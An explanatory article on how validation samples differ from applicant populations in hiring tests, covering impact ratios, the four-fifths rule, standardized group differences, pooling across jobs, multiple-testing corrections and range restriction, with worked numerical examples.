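# Validation samples, applicant populations and adverse impact in hiring tests

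## Hiring tests, pass rates and the people they are measured on

A hiring test scores or sorts job candidates so that an employer can decide whom to interview or hire. Many such tests pass members of one sex, or of some racial groups, at higher rates than others, and vendors often want to show that theirs do not. Their evidence comes from a validation sample, the people whose results a vendor uses to show that a test works or that it treats groups alike. The applicant population, the people who will actually take the test to get a particular job, may be younger than the sample, live in another part of the country, have less schooling or care more about the result. A figure that is correct for the sample can therefore be wrong for the applicants.

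### What counts as a hiring test

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), in the Code of Federal Regulations, define a "selection procedure" very broadly, as any measure that an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision. Four federal agencies wrote the guidelines to give US employers one set of principles on testing. The definition covers written tests, probationary periods, physical and educational requirements, and even casual interviews. It excludes recruiting, although recruiting does much to determine who takes the test.

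The traditional hiring tests are the ability test (verbal, numerical or reasoning questions), the work sample, in which the candidate does a piece of the job, and the interview scored on a fixed scale. Software has added others. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) describes games in which a model estimates a player's skills or checks whether the player resembles the employer's current staff. In recorded video interviews, models infer personality from facial expressions, sentence length and tone of voice. Other programs score résumés against a job description, and chatbots ask job seekers basic screening questions.

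An employer can write its own test, but many buy one from a specialist company, the vendor. One reason is the number of applicants, since the average job posting draws more than 100 candidates, according to the same survey. In April 2019, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of algorithmic tests for *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019). Eleven sold question-based tests, six analysed video and six used games, with some vendors offering more than one kind. Eight built tests from the client employer's own data, seven tailored a test to the client without using its data, and the researchers could not tell for the remaining three. The market has changed since, but these differences still matter, because a test built on one employer's staff comes with very different evidence from one built without data from any particular workforce.

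An employer that uses a vendor's test must still comply with the Uniform Guidelines, so it has good reason to ask which people the vendor counted in its pass rates.

### Selection rates, impact ratios and d

A group's selection rate, or pass rate, is the share of its test-takers who pass or whom the employer selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. *Questions & Answers*, a commentary on the Guidelines from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, gives an example. An employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants, a selection rate of 60%, and 12 of 40 Black applicants, a rate of 30%. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 30/60, or 0.5.

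Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group, regardless of intent. Suppose an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Relative to the white rate, the impact ratios for the other three groups are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the ratio for American Indian applicants is below 0.8.

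The four-fifths rule can mislead when the numbers are small or large. In another of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%). The ratio is 0.75, but if the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been higher. The agencies would not infer adverse impact from that difference alone. With large numbers, a ratio above 0.8 can still show adverse impact. If a bar on arrest records excluded 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide, 90% and 96% would pass, a ratio of 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, since chance could not explain the difference and Hispanic people would be two and a half times as likely to be excluded. That calculation uses nationwide figures rather than any employer's applicants. Under the Guidelines, a ratio below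 0.8 may also not count as adverse impact where special recruiting has made a group's candidates atypical of those who normally apply.

People who withdraw during the hiring process no longer count as applicants for this purpose, so a candidate who abandons a long online test drops out of the calculation. The agencies look first at the whole selection process for a job, from application form to final interview, while a vendor's pass rate covers only one step.

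Pass rates depend on where the employer sets the pass mark. To compare groups without fixing a pass mark, researchers use the standardized difference, d, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the average spread of scores within the groups:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation within the groups

The standard deviation measures how widely scores scatter around their average; where the two groups differ in spread, researchers pool the two figures. If group A averages 55 points, group B averages 50 and the standard deviation in each is 10, then d is 0.5. Assume further that scores in both groups follow the bell-shaped normal curve. The same half-point d then produces quite different impact ratios as the pass mark rises:

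| Pass mark | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 90.3% | 78.8% | 0.87 |
| 55 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 0.62 |
| 68 | 9.7% | 3.6% | 0.37 |

A buyer needs to know the pass mark behind a vendor's impact ratio, because an employer that sets a higher mark than the vendor did should expect a lower ratio, even if its applicants are exactly like the vendor's sample.

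### Adverse impact and disparate impact

Adverse impact is a statistic, while disparate impact is the US legal doctrine under which adverse impact can be unlawful discrimination even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disadvantaged Black applicants and employees. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without discriminatory intent.

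The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the steps of a claim. The person suing has to show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. (The same office concluded in that opinion that the Guidelines are unlawful, though private plaintiffs can still sue, as a lawyer points out in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*.)

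An impact ratio matters mainly at the first step of a disparate impact case, and even there it matters which people are counted. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers suing an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed to the high share of nonwhite workers in its cannery jobs and the low share in its other positions. The Supreme Court held that this comparison of existing staff was not enough and that the workers had to show that a specific hiring practice had produced the difference.

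A test with an impact ratio of 0.5 can be lawful if the employer can justify it, and a ratio of 0.9 does not guarantee that a test is lawful. The EEOC says the four-fifths rule does not allow up to 20% discrimination.

### Validation

To justify a test, an employer needs evidence that its scores relate to the job. Gathering this evidence is called validation, and the Uniform Guidelines recognise three kinds of evidence.

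Criterion evidence is a statistical link between test scores and a measure of work, called the criterion. For a sales job, it might be a correlation between scores and sales figures. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation, and the Guidelines generally call for one that chance would produce no more than one time in twenty. If the criterion is biased, a test that predicts it accurately will still look valid. Supervisors' ratings are a common criterion, and Fabris and colleagues cite research suggesting that stereotypes can lower them for women and Black employees.

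Content evidence shows that the test is a representative sample of the work, as when a programmer writes code in an interview. Under the Guidelines, an employer cannot rely mainly on content evidence for tests of intelligence, personality or judgment, or of skills that people will learn on the job. Many games and video interviews therefore need other evidence.

Construct evidence shows that a test measures an underlying characteristic, such as leadership, and that this characteristic matters for doing the job well.

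Evidence that a test predicts performance does not show how groups fare on it. A test can predict performance well and still pass one group at half the rate of another, while a lottery would pass every group at about the same rate and predict nothing. The link between the two questions is largely procedural, since the Guidelines require evidence of validity only where a test has adverse impact. Vendors' publicity has reflected this. In a table by Raghavan and colleagues, 15 of the 18 vendors mentioned bias, adverse impact or legal compliance on their websites, and three of them (HireVue, PredictiveHire and pymetrics) referred to the four-fifths rule. Only five mentioned validation, and two of those claimed it without giving any support.

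A criterion study needs people who have both a test score and a record of job performance, and researchers usually find them in one of two ways. In a concurrent study, they test incumbents (people who already hold the job) and compare their scores with performance data from about the same time. This can take weeks. In a predictive study, they test applicants, wait while the employer hires some of them, and compare the original scores with the hired applicants' later performance. This takes months or years, and the employer has to keep good records throughout.

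A predictive study has two samples, the applicants and the people hired. Suppose 500 people apply and take the test, and the employer hires 60. The researchers can calculate pass rates for all 500, but they can relate scores to job performance only among the 60. If the employer used the test to choose them, that group will include few low scorers. The researchers would learn more if the employer ignored the scores when hiring, but employers rarely agree to that.

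### Whose results the vendor counts

A vendor thus uses samples both to show that a test predicts performance and to show how groups fare on it. A sample that suits one purpose can be unsuitable for the other. For example, 300 call-centre employees with two years of sales records may be a good group on which to test prediction, but they are a poor guide to how applicants will fare, because they have all already passed the employer's selection. In addition, if only 12 of them are Black, one person passing or failing changes that group's pass rate by more than eight percentage points. With data on 40,000 applicants to dozens of employers that includes race and sex but nothing about their later work, the vendor can calculate stable pass rates but cannot check whether the test predicts performance.

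A vendor may draw on several groups of people, who differ in what the vendor knows about them and in what they had at stake when they took the test.

| People counted | Job performance on record? | Did a job depend on the score? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants to one job | Later, for those hired | Yes |
| Applicants to many jobs | Sometimes, for those hired | Yes, but different jobs |
| Current employees | Usually | Usually not |
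| Paid volunteers | Rarely | No |
| Stored past users | Depends on where they came from | Depends on where they came from |

Stored past users are past test-takers with known demographics, on whom a vendor checks pass rates before a test goes into use. Vendors may call them a reference set, and the set can mix people from any of the other rows. An impact ratio calculated across applicants to many jobs or employers is a pooled figure, and an employer filling one position cannot assume it describes that position.

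Even for the same job, one round of applicants is an imperfect guide to the next. The employer may advertise somewhere new, or move the test from the start of the process to after a résumé screen. Fabris and colleagues note that biased decisions at an early stage leave later samples that misrepresent some groups, so the mix of people who take a test can depend on when in the process it is given.

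For the same test and pass mark, an impact ratio measured on one set of people holds for another if each group passes at the same rate in both sets. The ratio can also hold if every group's pass rate rises or falls in the same proportion. Having the same percentage of women or of Black candidates in both sets is not enough, because the women in a paid panel may score quite differently from the women who apply for a warehouse job in Ohio.

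## How the make-up of the test-taking group changes the impact ratio

An impact ratio measured on one set of people may not hold for another, even if the test stays the same. The new people may score higher or lower relative to the pass mark, the groups may have applied for different jobs, or the numbers may be so small that chance determines the result. Any of these effects can move a ratio across the 0.8 line in either direction, and a reader can check the arithmetic of each with a spreadsheet.

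### Score gap and pass mark

Suppose a job has one pass mark, and two groups' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Let z be the number of standard deviations from group A's average up to the pass mark (negative if the mark is below the average). If group B's average is d standard deviations lower, the pass mark is z + d standard deviations above group B's average.

The function Φ, the Greek capital phi, turns these distances into pass rates. It gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point. Φ(0) is 0.50, because half of the people score below the average, and Φ(1) is 0.84. The people who pass are the ones above the mark, so:

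Group A's pass rate = 1 − Φ(z)

Group B's pass rate = 1 − Φ(z + d)

Impact ratio = [1 − Φ(z + d)] / [1 − Φ(z)]

If 25% of group A passes, the pass mark is 0.674 standard deviations above group A's average. With a d of 1.0, it is 1.674 standard deviations above group B's average, so 1 − Φ(1.674), or 4.7%, of group B passes and the impact ratio is 0.19. With a d of 0.9, 5.8% of group B passes and the ratio is 0.23. With a d of 0.7, 8.5% passes and the ratio is 0.34.

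These pass rates come from Roth, Bevier and colleagues (2001), *Ethnic Group Differences in Cognitive Ability in Employment and Educational Settings*, which took its method from Sackett and Ellingson (1997). Psychologists had come to use a d of 1.0 as the standard gap between the average scores of White and Black test-takers on general cognitive tests, though scores vary much more within each group than between them. Roth and colleagues combined the existing studies and found smaller gaps among people applying for the same job. An employer that assumes a d of 1.0 when the true figure for its applicants is 0.7 would expect 4.7% of Black applicants to pass, about 45% below the actual 8.5%.

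The formula can also be run backwards, to find how large a gap a test can have before its ratio drops below 0.8:

| Share of group A that passes | Largest d with a ratio of at least 0.8 |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.12 |
| 25% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.94 |

A gap of an eighth of a standard deviation is hard to see in a chart of scores, but it breaks the four-fifths rule if the employer selects only the top tenth of group A. *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off* (Sackett, De Corte and Lievens, 2009) has a fuller grid, covering gaps of up to 1.5 standard deviations and pass rates from 1% to 99%.

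The same test can therefore meet the four-fifths rule with one set of test-takers and fail it with another. With a d of 0.2, if 60% of group A passes, 52% of group B does, and the impact ratio is 0.87. If 20% of group A passes, 14.9% of group B does, and the ratio is 0.74.

An employer can get a lower impact ratio than the test's vendor did, even if the pass mark is the same. Suppose the pass mark is 55 points and the standard deviation is 10. The vendor tries the test on volunteers, among whom group A averages 57.5 and group B 55.5, and gets a ratio of 0.87. The employer's applicants score lower, averaging 46.6 and 44.6. The gap is still two points and d is still 0.2, but group A's pass rate falls from 60% to 20%, and the ratio falls to 0.74. The whole drop in the ratio comes from a difference in ability between volunteers and applicants that is the same for both groups.

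In practice d usually changes as well. For example, it tends to be smaller among current employees because the employer has already turned away many low scorers, which narrows the range of scores.

A very low pass mark produces a high impact ratio, which may hide a large difference in rejection rates. If a test with a d of 0.5 passes 90% of group A, the ratio is 0.87, but the test rejects 10% of group A and 22% of group B. For a test that most people pass, a buyer should also look at the rejection rates, as the federal agencies do in their arrest-record example.

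The formula assumes that both groups' scores follow a normal curve and are equally spread, and even a small difference in spread can change the ratio considerably. Suppose that the two groups have the same average, so that d is zero, but group B's standard deviation is 10% smaller. At a mark that 10% of group A clears, only 7.7% of group B does, because a narrower group has fewer very high scorers, and the ratio is 0.77. At a mark that 90% of group A clears, group B does slightly better. Scores also depart from the normal curve, for example when many people reach the maximum, and the errors are worst for very high or very low pass marks. The formula is for buyers who have only summary figures. A vendor that has the individual scores should instead count how many people in each group clear the employer's mark.

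### Mixing jobs together

Vendors often add up results over many jobs. A group's overall pass rate is then an average of its pass rates in the separate jobs, weighted by where its members applied:

Overall pass rate = sum over jobs of (share of the group's applicants in that job × the group's pass rate in that job)

The weights differ between groups if the groups apply for different jobs, and this can do strange things to the ratio. Consider two jobs, one with a hard test and one with an easy one:

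| | White applicants | Passed | Black applicants | Passed | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard job | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 42 (21%) | 0.70 |
| Easy job | 200 | 160 (80%) | 800 | 448 (56%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 1,000 | 490 (49%) | White applicants now have the lower rate |

Black applicants pass at 70% of the White rate in each job, well below four-fifths. In the pooled figures they pass more often than White applicants, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The pooled impact ratio for White applicants is 40/49, or 0.82, so a vendor could truthfully report that its test meets the four-fifths rule for both groups.

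The reversal comes from where people applied. Overall, the White rate minus the Black rate is −9 percentage points. The gaps inside the two jobs are 9 and 24 points in favour of White applicants, and weighting them by the White applicants' job mix gives 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 24 = 12 points. The other −21 points arise because most Black applicants went for the job with the high pass rate. (Weighting by the Black applicants' mix splits the total differently, into 21 and −30, but the signs are the same.)

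Pooling can also create the appearance of adverse impact when neither job shows any. Suppose both groups pass at 30% in the hard job and 80% in the easy one. If 80% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants choose the easy job, the pooled pass rates are 70% and 40%. The pooled ratio is then 0.57, even though the ratio within each job is 1.0.

If both groups are spread over the jobs in the same proportions, no reversal can happen, because the pooled ratio of group B's pass rate to group A's lies between the lowest and highest ratios for the individual jobs. The pooled ratio can still be close to 1 when the ratio for one job is low. Suppose 900 people from each group apply for warehouse work, where 60% of both groups pass, and 100 from each apply to be supervisors, where 20% of group A and 10% of group B pass. The pooled rates are 56% and 55%, a ratio of 0.98, while the ratio for supervisors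 is 0.50.

The segments can also be regions, employers, age bands or levels of schooling, and the same arithmetic applies to a single job. Suppose that, in both group A and group B, 60% of people with degrees pass a test and 30% of people without degrees pass. A vendor recruits a panel in which half of each group has a degree. Both groups pass at 45%, so the impact ratio is 1.0. Among the employer's applicants, 70% of group A and 30% of group B have degrees, so the pass rates are 51% and 39%, and the ratio is 0.76. These ratios would be the same even if each group's share of the panel matched its share of the applicants. The four-fifths rule compares the two pass rates regardless of why they differ, so an employer that relied on the panel would have a ratio below the 0.8 threshold among its own applicants.

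Pooling applications across positions can hide low impact ratios in individual positions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions, all screened by models from the vendor pymetrics. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to put down to chance.

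Grouping similar occupations together still hid adverse impact in individual positions. For computer and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, yet 8 of the 48 positions in that group showed adverse impact even after a correction for the number of positions examined. The researchers argue that the federal standard applies to each job, because the agencies designed it to judge single employers. They give the example of a vendor whose models recommend only men to be doctors and only women to be nurses, but whose overall pass rates for the two sexes could be equal.

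Vendors and researchers who quote d instead of pass rates have the same problem. Roth and colleagues combined studies of the Wonderlic, a widely used cognitive test, and found a gap between White and Black applicants of 1.00 when they pooled applicants to all jobs. Within single jobs, the gap averaged 0.86 for simple work and 0.73 for work of medium complexity. If 25% of White applicants pass, a d of 1.00 implies an impact ratio of 0.19, while a d of 0.73 implies 0.32. Here the pooled figure overstated the test's adverse impact for the typical job.

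### Chance

A pass rate estimated from a small sample can be inaccurate. Sackett and colleagues give an example in which 300 people apply, 60 of them from a minority group, and the employer hires 30. If the groups score equally well on average, the minority group should get about six of the jobs. If it gets four, its selection rate is 4/60, or 6.7%, against 26/240, or 10.8%, for the majority, a ratio of 0.62. Four or fewer minority hires will occur in 24.2% of such samples, so a test with no average score gap would appear to break the four-fifths rule that often.

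Chance can also raise the observed ratio above its true value. With a true d of 0.2, the formula gives a ratio of about 0.69 when 10% of the majority group is hired. In samples of this size, the observed ratio still reaches 0.8 in 47% of cases, and in 27.5% the minority group's hiring rate equals or exceeds the majority's. A vendor that ran one small trial could honestly publish such a result.

In *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) also found through simulations that the rule often indicated adverse impact when the groups did not differ.

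The usual check is a two-proportion z-test, which asks how often a gap this large would turn up if the two groups' true pass rates were equal. Write p₁ and p₂ for the observed pass rates, n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of people, and p for the pass rate of both groups combined. Then:

test statistic = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Statisticians also write this statistic as z, but it is unrelated to the pass mark. If the true rates are equal, the statistic falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 in about 5% of samples. By convention, researchers call such a result statistically significant.

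Pass rates of 50% and 39% give an impact ratio of 0.78. With 100 people in each group, p is 0.445, the denominator is 0.070, and the statistic is 0.11/0.070, or about 1.6. A gap this large is not rare enough to rule out chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the denominator shrinks to 0.022 and the statistic rises to 4.9, which chance would produce less than once in a million samples. At these pass rates, the difference becomes significant at about 157 people per group.

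The significance test shows only whether the pass rates differ. A confidence interval is more useful for judging whether the ratio is below 0.8. For these pass rates, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval for the ratio of 0.57 to 1.07 with 100 people per group, and 0.71 to 0.86 with 1,000 per group. So even with 2,000 people in total, when group B almost certainly passes less often, the true ratio could be above or below 0.8. With very large samples, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. For example, with 100,000 people in each group, pass rates of 50% and 49% give a test statistic of 4.5 and a ratio of 0.98.

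The federal agencies chose the four-fifths rule over a significance test as their main measure because, as the EEOC explains in its commentary, a significance test on small numbers will usually fail to confirm even a large real difference. In the example above, if the true rates are 50% and 39% and there are 100 people per group, the statistic passes 1.96 only about a third of the time. A vendor that reports "no statistically significant difference" from a sample of that size tells readers very little, since it would probably have found none whether or not the true rates differed that much.

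When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the Guidelines, in the text that the EEOC (2024) has in force, let the agencies look at results over a longer period, or at results from elsewhere if the other user applied the procedure in the same manner and in similar circumstances. (The commission has since sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.) The condition about similar circumstances is important because using results from elsewhere brings back the problem of pooling. Five years of applicants to one job at one company make a reasonable pool. Adding applicants to forty other companies makes the estimate steadier, but it is no longer an estimate of the impact ratio among the first company's applicants.

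#### Testing many jobs at once

Examining each job separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If a vendor checks 20 jobs at the 5% level and none has a true gap, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming that the results for different jobs are independent. With 100 jobs it is over 99%, and about five will look significant by chance. This makes it easy for a vendor to dismiss an awkward result as a false alarm, or for a critic to present false alarms as proof of bias.

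The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 jobs, a result counts only if chance would produce it less than once in 2,000 samples. This keeps false alarms rare but misses many real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and aims to limit the share of false alarms among the flagged jobs. The analyst calculates a p-value for each job, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the true rates are equal. She ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with 5% × rank / number of jobs. She then finds the last job in the ranking whose p-value is within its limit, and flags that job and every job before it.

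For ten jobs, the calculation might look like this:

| Rank | p-value | Limit (0.05 × rank / 10) | Within limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 to 10 | 0.20 or more | 0.035 to 0.050 | No |

Without a correction, six jobs have a p-value below 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg flags four, and Bonferroni flags two.

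The Benjamini–Hochberg correction considerably changes the pymetrics figures. Before applying it, Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 136 of 772 positions (17.6%). After the correction, 82 positions remained (the 10.6% quoted earlier). For Hispanic applicants, the count fell from 46 of 748 positions to 6. Noise could therefore explain most of the apparent adverse impact against Hispanic applicants, but not most of that against Black applicants.

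The researchers add that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in law, because an agency can choose to investigate only the positions that look bad. The correction is also meant for someone who searches through hundreds of positions, whereas an employer with a single vacancy makes only one comparison. A position that is no longer flagged after the correction may still be unfair, because many positions have few applicants who state their race, and a real gap there may never reach significance.

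The same issue affects audits of AI systems. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate when they make decisions, reports 34 comparisons between groups of fictional applicants whose names suggest a race and sex. The impact ratio fell below 0.8 in one comparison. In a hiring task, one model selected 50.0% of the applicants with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women, a ratio of 0.774. The gap remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, but *AgentFairBench* treats the figure as a screening result because it rests on 24 hand-picked profiles. A significance test can't make those profiles a sample of any applicant population.

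### Reading a vendor's single number

Suppose a vendor advertises an impact ratio of 0.90 for Black candidates, and an employer plans to use the test for a job where it can take forward only about 15% of White applicants. The employer cannot predict the impact ratio for that job from the advertised ratio alone, so it should also ask for the two pass rates. In this example, the vendor replies that 60% of White and 54% of Black test-takers passed.

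The employer can calculate d from these rates. On the standard normal curve, 60% of the distribution lies above −0.253 and 54% lies above −0.100, so d is the difference, 0.153. The employer's own pass rate of 15% corresponds to a z of 1.036, so the predicted pass rate for the lower-scoring group is 1 − Φ(1.036 + 0.153), or 11.7%. The predicted impact ratio is 11.7/15, or 0.78.

That prediction holds only if a d of 0.15 describes the applicants for this job. If the vendor's figure covers forty jobs, the gap in any one of them could be much larger or could favor the other group, as the example with the hard and easy jobs shows. The employer cannot calculate the gap for one job from the pooled rates. It needs a table of each group's headcount and pass rate for every job, or at least for jobs like its own. It could then also recalculate the overall rates for its own mix of applicants. If the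 vendor says it cannot break the figure down because there are too few people in each job, the employer can learn little about this job from the 0.90.

The table should give the number of people in each group next to every ratio, and say how many jobs the vendor tested and whether it corrected for testing that many. "No adverse impact in any of 40 jobs" is good evidence if each job had thousands of applicants from each group, but almost no evidence if the typical job had 30 Black applicants.

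The employer's own first results will not be enough to check the predicted ratio of 0.78 either. With 160 White and 40 Black applicants, the employer would expect 24 White applicants and between four and five Black applicants to pass. If three Black applicants pass instead, the ratio is 0.50, and if six pass, it is 1.0. The employer will need results from several rounds of hiring for the same job, with the same pass mark.

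## Applicants, current employees and paid volunteers

An employer may need years to collect enough applicants for one job, and a vendor with a new test has none. Vendors therefore often test people who are easier to reach, such as an employer's current staff or volunteers who take the test online for a small payment. Because staff have already passed the employer's selection, testing them usually makes the gap between groups look smaller than it is among applicants. Volunteers have no job at stake, and testing them can make the gap look either smaller or larger.

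### How hiring narrows the scores

Suppose that equal numbers of people from groups A and B apply for a job. Group A averages 60 points on a test, group B averages 50, and the standard deviation in each group is 10, so d is 1.0. The employer hires everyone who scores at least 60, which means half of group A and 16% of group B. The scores of those hired bunch together above the pass mark. Both groups' averages are higher among those hired than among applicants, but group B's increases more because only its highest scorers were hired.

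| | Applicants | People hired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A's average | 60 | 68.0 |
| Group B's average | 50 | 65.3 |
| Group A's standard deviation | 10 | 6.0 |
| Group B's standard deviation | 10 | 4.5 |
| d | 1.0 | 0.48 |

Psychologists call this range restriction. The gap falls by almost three quarters, from 10 points to 2.7. But d is the gap divided by the spread, and because the spread also shrinks, d falls by only about half.

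A vendor that tested only these employees could be badly wrong about adverse impact. Every employee passes at the existing pass mark, so the impact ratio is 1.0, but it was 0.32 among the applicants. If the vendor used the d of 0.48 to forecast the ratio at a stricter mark that 25% of group A's applicants would pass, it would expect 0.50, when the true ratio is 0.19.

The test's correlation with job performance shrinks too. Write r for the correlation among applicants and u for the standard deviation among the people hired, divided by the standard deviation among applicants. Then:

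correlation among the people hired = u × r / √[1 + r²(u² − 1)]

If an employer hires the top half of a single normally distributed group, the people hired have 60% of the group's spread, so u is 0.60. A correlation of 0.50 among the applicants then becomes 0.33 among the people hired. A vendor that tests employees will therefore tend to understate how well its test predicts performance, which hurts its sales. It will also tend to understate the gap between groups, which makes the test easier to sell.

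Real scores bunch in the same way. In *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings*, Roth, Le and colleagues (2014) used the scores of more than 3,000 people who had applied to be administrative assistants in the agencies of a southern US state. They calculated how much the scores would vary if the agencies had kept only the top scorers. With the top 80%, the standard deviation fell to 75% of its original value among White applicants and to 64% among Black applicants. With the top 60%, it fell to 62% and 52%. The pass mark excludes a larger share of the lower-scoring group, so that group's remaining scores are closer together.

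This unevenness can make a test falsely appear to predict performance better for one group than for another. The 2014 paper repeats an older calculation in which the true correlation is 0.50 for both groups, the gap is one standard deviation and the employer hires 40% of White applicants. Among those hired, the correlation falls to 0.31 for White employees and 0.23 for Black employees. In real employment studies, the average correlations were 0.19 and 0.16. Simulations by Roth, Le and colleagues suggest that range restriction alone could produce a difference of that kind, but not the much larger one in military data.

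### Hiring on something other than the test

In the example above, the employer hired people on the same test that the vendor later studied, which is direct restriction. Staff who take a new test for a validation study were usually hired another way, such as by interview. Restriction is then indirect, and it narrows the test scores only to the extent that the interview and the test rank people similarly.

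Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, calculated how much hiring narrows the spread of test scores. If an employer hires the top half of its applicants on the test itself, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 0.60 of that among all applicants. If it hires the top half on another method that correlates 0.5 with the test, the restriction is indirect and the standard deviation falls only to 0.92. For an employer that hires one applicant in ten, the figures are 0.41 and 0.89. Measurement error in the test makes the indirect effect smaller still. The researchers found no correlations much above 0.5 between different kinds of selection method, and concluded that indirect restriction is usually slight.

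That conclusion is about the spread of scores, however, and the gap between groups can shrink much more. Suppose the employer hires from the same applicants, who average 60 and 50 on the test, but uses an interview instead. Group B also averages one standard deviation lower in the interview, interview and test scores correlate at 0.5 within each group, and half of group A is hired. The employees keep about 91% of the applicants' spread on the test, but the gap falls from 10 points to 6.4, and d from 1.0 to 0.70. If the two groups had done equally well in the interview, the gap would have stayed at 10 points and d would have risen slightly, to 1.09. The effect on d depends on how the groups fared in the original selection, which a vendor cannot tell from the spread of test scores.

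Employees also pass more often than applicants, which raises the impact ratio further. In the example where group B did worse in the interview, if 25% of group A's applicants cleared the pass mark, about 38% of group A's employees and 15% of group B's employees would clear it. The impact ratio is 0.40 among employees, about twice the 0.19 among applicants.

### Correcting d

If the vendor knows how widely the applicants' scores were spread, it can try to undo direct restriction. The method treats d as a correlation in another form. Code group A as 1 and group B as 0, and let r be the correlation between a person's code and test score. If p is group B's share of the people tested, then:

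r / √(1 − r²) = d × √[p(1 − p)]

The standard correction for direct restriction multiplies the left-hand side by U, which is the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by that of all employees' scores. Write P for group B's share of the applicants, keep p for its share of the employees, and convert back to d:

d among applicants = d among employees × U × √[p(1 − p) / (P(1 − P))]

If both groups hold the same share of applicants and employees, the last term is 1 and the vendor simply multiplies d by U.

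In the first example, the standard deviation for both groups combined was 11.18 points among the applicants and 5.81 among the people hired, so U is 1.92. Group B made up half of the applicants and 24% of the people hired. The corrected d is 0.48 × 1.92 × 0.855, or 0.79. That is closer to the true 1.0 than the raw 0.48, but still well short of it, even though this employer hired strictly by test score and the vendor knew the applicants' standard deviation exactly.

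The shortfall arises because the correction for correlations assumes that the average of one variable changes along a straight line as the other rises, with equal scatter throughout. Group B's share of the people at each score instead falls steeply in the middle of the range and then flattens towards zero among high scorers. The employees come from the flat part, so a straight line drawn through their scores is too shallow. The formula also assumes that the employer hired from the top down on this test alone and that the people who turned down offers were no different from those who accepted. The formula does not apply to indirect restriction, because the vendor would also need to know the groups' results in the earlier selection.

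The vendor often has no applicant scores from which to calculate U. It can instead use the spread in a test publisher's norms, which describe how a large reference group scored, but that group is usually more varied than the applicants for one job. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues cite research that found the spread of scores among a job's applicants was about 10% smaller than in the whole workforce on cognitive tests, and about 4% smaller than in broad norms on personality tests.

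### Gaps among applicants and among employees

The 2001 meta-analysis by Roth and colleagues remains a useful guide to how much difference this makes. The researchers searched databases and reference lists, and asked six test publishers and 16 other researchers for unpublished results. They kept studies of people aged 14 or over that gave scores for individuals of known ethnicity, and averaged the values of d, giving larger samples more weight. Too few studies reported the figures needed to correct for range restriction, so the researchers analysed applicants and employees separately.

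They also warned that the averages cannot show how able any one candidate is, since every group includes exceptionally able people. The meta-analysis does not examine whether the tests are biased or why the gaps exist.

The Black–White comparisons together cover more than 6.2 million people, but about 5.4 million of them took educational tests such as the SAT. Two large databases dominate the industrial data, one of applicants who took the Wonderlic and one of employees who took the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery. The researchers therefore reported the results with and without these two databases.

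| Black–White d | Applicants | Employees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General ability, without the two databases | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| General ability, with the two databases | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Verbal ability, without the two databases | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Mathematical ability, without the two databases | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Air force officer test | 1.19 | 0.46 |

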